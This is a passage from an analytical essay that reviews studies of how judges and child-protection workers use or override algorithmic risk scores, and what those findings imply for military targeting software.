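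For planned strikes, which can usually wait, a safer rule would be to hold fire if either the person or the software objects. This would prevent only the errors that the person or the software notices, and the school in Minab might still have been approved as a target. In air defence, people can also die because a unit held fire, so neither rule is safe by default.

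## Which findings hold in courts and child protection

Judges who set bail and social workers who decide which families to investigate often see a risk score that they may override. Courts, agencies and hospitals keep records that let researchers study how these officials use the scores in their ordinary work and what happens to people afterwards.

### Missing outcomes

A court can find out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases that person first. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this *The Selective Labels Problem* in 2017, because earlier human decisions determine which cases have a "label", or known outcome. Similarly, once a child protection agency intervenes in a family, it can't learn what would have happened to the child otherwise.

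Missing outcomes can make a test of an algorithm misleading. Suppose 100 defendants have identical criminal records, so the algorithm gives them all the same score. The judge releases 40 whose relatives have come to court to vouch for them, and 4 of the 40 later miss their trial. If the judge had released the other 60, 24 of them would have missed theirs. The true rate of missed trials for this score is 28 per cent, but the court's records show 10 per cent because they cover only the defendants who were released.

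Past records are also better for testing strict software than lenient software. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from his work on small loans. If the software would have refused a loan that a loan officer approved, the repayment record shows which of them was right. If the software would have approved a loan that the officer refused, there is no repayment record to check.

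Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018) got round part of the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by comparing lenient and strict judges. Courts often assign cases more or less at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to return to court, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail to return. The researchers can have an algorithm pick the 10 it rates as riskiest from the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known. If 8 of those 10 failed to return, jailing all 10 would have left 80 releases and 10 failures to return, compared with the strict judge's 15.

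Kleinberg and his co-authors concluded that an algorithm could outperform the judges, who seemed to treat irrelevant details as informative. But the method can test only an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judge did, and it relies on judges disagreeing. For cases where experts consistently agree, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes treating their agreement as a sign that they are right. This is risky if they all make the same mistake, as the successive reviewers of the Minab school apparently did.

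More importantly, the simulation compared judges with an algorithm that decided alone. It couldn't show what judges would do if they saw the algorithm's score and were free to reject it.

### Judges who see a score

In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. An earlier version of the paper reported longer sentences for defendants with higher scores and shorter ones for those with lower scores, and found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The state had explicitly told judges that the tool was meant to reduce the prison population, according to the summary of a talk by Stevenson hosted by HDSI (2021), a data-science initiative at Harvard.

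The judges systematically departed from the tool's recommendations, which suggests that they had other goals. For instance, a judge might think that a young defendant deserves a lighter sentence even if the score is high. Such a judge may have assessed the risk correctly, so the override isn't necessarily algorithm aversion.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a cleaner comparison because the judge saw risk scores and a bail recommendation only when the case number ended in an even digit (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Court staff used each arrestee's age and criminal history to calculate the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula turned these scores into a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the person on a signature bond, which requires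 only a signed promise to return.

The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions in the first 1,891 cases. The table uses figures from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) to compare those decisions with the tool's recommendations, which staff calculated for every case.

| Share of cases | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
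|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, tool recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge demanded bail, tool recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All signature bonds | 74.8% | 74.4% |

The judge agreed with the tool in three quarters of cases after seeing it and in 70 per cent without seeing it, so it probably changed only a small share of decisions. An auditor with only the right-hand column could not make this comparison and might conclude that the judge followed the tool in three quarters of cases. The judge gave signature bonds to about the same share of people in both groups, though perhaps to slightly different kinds of people.

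Ben-Michael and his co-authors found a way to test whether those changes were improvements, despite the missing outcomes. Count it as a mistake if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court, or demands bail from someone who would have returned without it. Let R be the share of all arrestees who received a signature bond and missed court, B the share from whom the judge demanded bail, and M the unknown share who would miss court if everyone received a signature bond. Then M − R of those facing bail would have missed court, and the judge demanded bail needlessly from the other B − (M − R). The total share of mistakes is

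R + B − (M − R) = 2R + B − M.

Nobody knows M, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so subtracting one total from the other cancels it out. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, R and B are 23.1 and 25.2 per cent without the scores, and 23.3 and 25.6 per cent with them. By this calculation, the judge's error rate was about 0.8 percentage points higher with the scores. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval from the same counts runs from about 7 points lower to 8 points higher. The trial therefore rules out a large improvement, but not a moderate one. It also seems to have involved only one judge, according to Grimon and Mills, who ran a later trial in child protection.

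Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judge in predicting who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people. They could establish this because, when the two disagreed, the judge had usually given a signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail, so the court knew what the person did after release. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

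Those comparisons treat needless bail and a missed court date as equally bad. Imai and colleagues conclude that the tool's recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a county considers new crimes and missed court dates serious enough.

### From a score to a recommendation

Courts usually introduce risk scores and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changes decisions. The economist Alex Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated their effects using a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there already had risk scores when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail from defendants rated low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, and defendants rated high risk could serve as a comparison group because they received no such recommendation.

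Lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that rise came from another part of the policy, which required judges to consider the scores. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the scores in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

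Even for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, lenient decisions became about 15 percentage points more common. Judges can hardly have learned anything new about those defendants from the score. Albright's explanation is that judges expect less blame if they release someone on the tool's recommendation and that person commits a crime. This fits the earlier account of blame thresholds, although judges may also have read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted.

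Albright also cites Hausman (2024), who found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of the recommendations.

### Good and bad overrides

Dane County's judge did better than the tool, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 per cent of judges in a US city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

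These results don't contradict each other. The Dane County judge may have resembled the successful 10 per cent, and the two places used different tools. A third study, by Ashesh Rambachan, estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That figure doesn't measure overrides, so the share of judges who override badly could be much larger.

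A court might want to let only its best judges override the tool, but identifying them would take a lot of data. If a judge's overrides are right 55 per cent of the time, a sample of 100 overrides gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 45 to 65 per cent. With 1,000 overrides, the interval narrows to about 52 to 58 per cent. The court would also need to know whether each override was right, which it can't observe for the people it kept in jail.

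The same judge may also use a tool differently from one month to the next. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards. Closer public attention increased reliance on the tool, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

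Judges may also apply the same information from a tool differently to different people, and testing the tool's accuracy would not reveal this. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* summarises an experiment with written cases in which some judges saw an estimate of the defendant's risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the probability of a prison sentence from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent for affluent defendants, but raised it from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent for relatively poor ones.

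### When the score is wrong

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied whether staff at a child-maltreatment hotline could recognise bad advice. The staff decided which calls needed an investigation, with the help of a risk score that a software fault sometimes miscalculated. The researchers could identify the wrong scores because the correct ones could be calculated later. Once staff had the tool, their decisions moved closer to its assessments overall, but they were less likely to follow it when the score it showed was wrong.

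Their other information, including what the caller had reported, probably helped, because a very low score for a family with an alarming history might have looked odd. But the fault caused calculation errors. A correctly calculated score can also mislead, for example when the model lacks an important fact, and such errors may be harder to notice.

Miscalculations sometimes influence officials. Albright describes a study of older sentencing guidelines in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that judges gave different sentences when arithmetic mistakes made the recommendations too high or too low. The hotline finding is compatible with this, since staff may have followed many wrong scores while following correct ones more often.

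### The Colorado trial

In the largest trial of such a tool described here, children did better even though social workers didn't follow the scores closely. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025, revised February 2026) studied 4,681 children reported to a child protection agency in Colorado between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and sent an investigator to about 30 per cent of families.

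The software gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the agency was to place the child in foster care within two years. That likelihood was 14 per cent at a score of 15 and 48 per cent at a score of 20. The model used the family's past records but not the new allegation. The teams could see scores only for a randomly selected group of households, and each household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The teams recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of cases where it was available.

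Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so the researchers could compare the groups without relying on the agency's view of which children were in danger.

Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 132 per 1,000 children instead of 166. The published standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from 43 per cent fewer to 2 per cent more. Five other types of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, but none of the six falls was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. An index combining all six was narrowly significant (p = 0.046). The trial detected no change in new reports to the agency or in foster-care placements, though it was too small to detect even fairly large effects on placements.

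With the tool, the workers seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families in total or become more likely to investigate children with high scores. When teams had the tool, investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent when teams didn't have it. The children whom those teams decided not to investigate also suffered somewhat less harm afterwards.

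The teams' notes suggest how this happened. Teams with the tool wrote more about brothers, sisters and custody, and about whether a problem was new or old. The score summarised a long history that workers would otherwise have had to piece together, which may have left them more time for the new allegation. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases, such as those where teams had long discussions or expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing a score, whatever its value, reminded workers to consider the family's history.

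Following the score more strictly would probably not have helped much. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams could not see the score, but only about 0.1 above when they could. With the score, the teams had apparently already found most of the children whom a compulsory investigation would have protected.

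Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, they found no clear advantage over workers with the tool. They describe this as evidence that people and algorithm together do better than either alone. Their evidence on harm is weaker than that claim suggests, because the difference between workers with the tool and the algorithm alone could be due to chance. They have better evidence that the algorithm alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families.

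### Why past accuracy is a poor guide

The Colorado model was fairly accurate on past data. Given one child whom the agency later placed in foster care and one whom it did not, the model gave the higher risk score to the child who was placed about 76 per cent of the time. But nobody could have predicted the fall in injuries from that figure, because workers achieved the fall without shifting investigations towards children with high scores. In Virginia, sentences did move in the direction of the scores, but public safety didn't detectably improve. Neither a tool's accuracy nor how closely officials follow it is therefore a reliable measure of its value.

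One reason is that a risk score doesn't predict how much an official can reduce the risk. Suppose one child has a 48 per cent risk of serious harm, but a social worker already visits every week, so another investigation would lower the risk only to 46 per cent. A second child has a 14 per cent risk, which an investigation would cut to 7 per cent. Investigating the second child would prevent more harm, even though the first has a much higher score. In the Colorado trial, the agency had already investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year.

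The same distinction applies to a list of targets. Software may correctly rank a warehouse as the building most likely to contain weapons, but destroying it would make little difference if the enemy has already moved its troops elsewhere. A commander who skips the warehouse for that reason may be using the tool well.

### What carries over to armed forces

Like judges, commanders have private information and goals that a score leaves out, so the variation among judges is a reason to expect the same among officers. An army that measures only the average accuracy of overrides could miss a few officers who reliably improve on the software and many who do worse. It could look for both groups in exercises.

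Rank could change how officers use their freedom to override a tool. Virginia's judges could depart from the state's recommendations, whereas an army can order its staff to follow the software. If most officers override as badly as the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied, such an order might improve accuracy in familiar conditions. But it would also stop officers from acting on things they know and the software doesn't, which matters most when the enemy changes its methods. In Colorado, a supervisor usually looked up the score, but the team discussed each case until everyone agreed. A headquarters where the senior officer announces the software's recommendation and then asks for objections may not get the same benefit.

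Kentucky's experience suggests that adding the words "recommended for strike" to a probability could increase strikes, even if the probability stayed the same. A label advising officers to hold fire might instead make them more cautious. An army could test this by showing some teams only the probability and others the probability plus a recommendation.

Courts don't learn what jailed defendants would have done if released, whereas armies often don't learn what was in the buildings they left alone. Dane County's method could still help. An army could show recommendations only for even-numbered targets, then compare the number of mistakes in the two groups without checking the targets it spared, because random assignment would make the share of real military targets about equal in both. But it would have to establish what it had hit, and damage assessments often can't show this.

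Courts also have safeguards that targeting lacks. A defendant has a lawyer and can challenge detention, and a successful challenge ends it. Nobody can represent the people in a building before a secret strike, and an appeal afterwards can't undo their deaths. Researchers have also obtained court files from Wisconsin and hospital records from Colorado, but the US military has classified even which strikes in Somalia used Maven.

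The time available differs less clearly between civilian and military decisions. Judges usually decide bail in minutes, while a military staff may have days to examine a fixed target. The Colorado teams discussed most reports on the next weekday after they arrived, and about a quarter of the discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. The Colorado results are therefore more relevant to planned strikes than to air defence, which rarely leaves time for such discussions.
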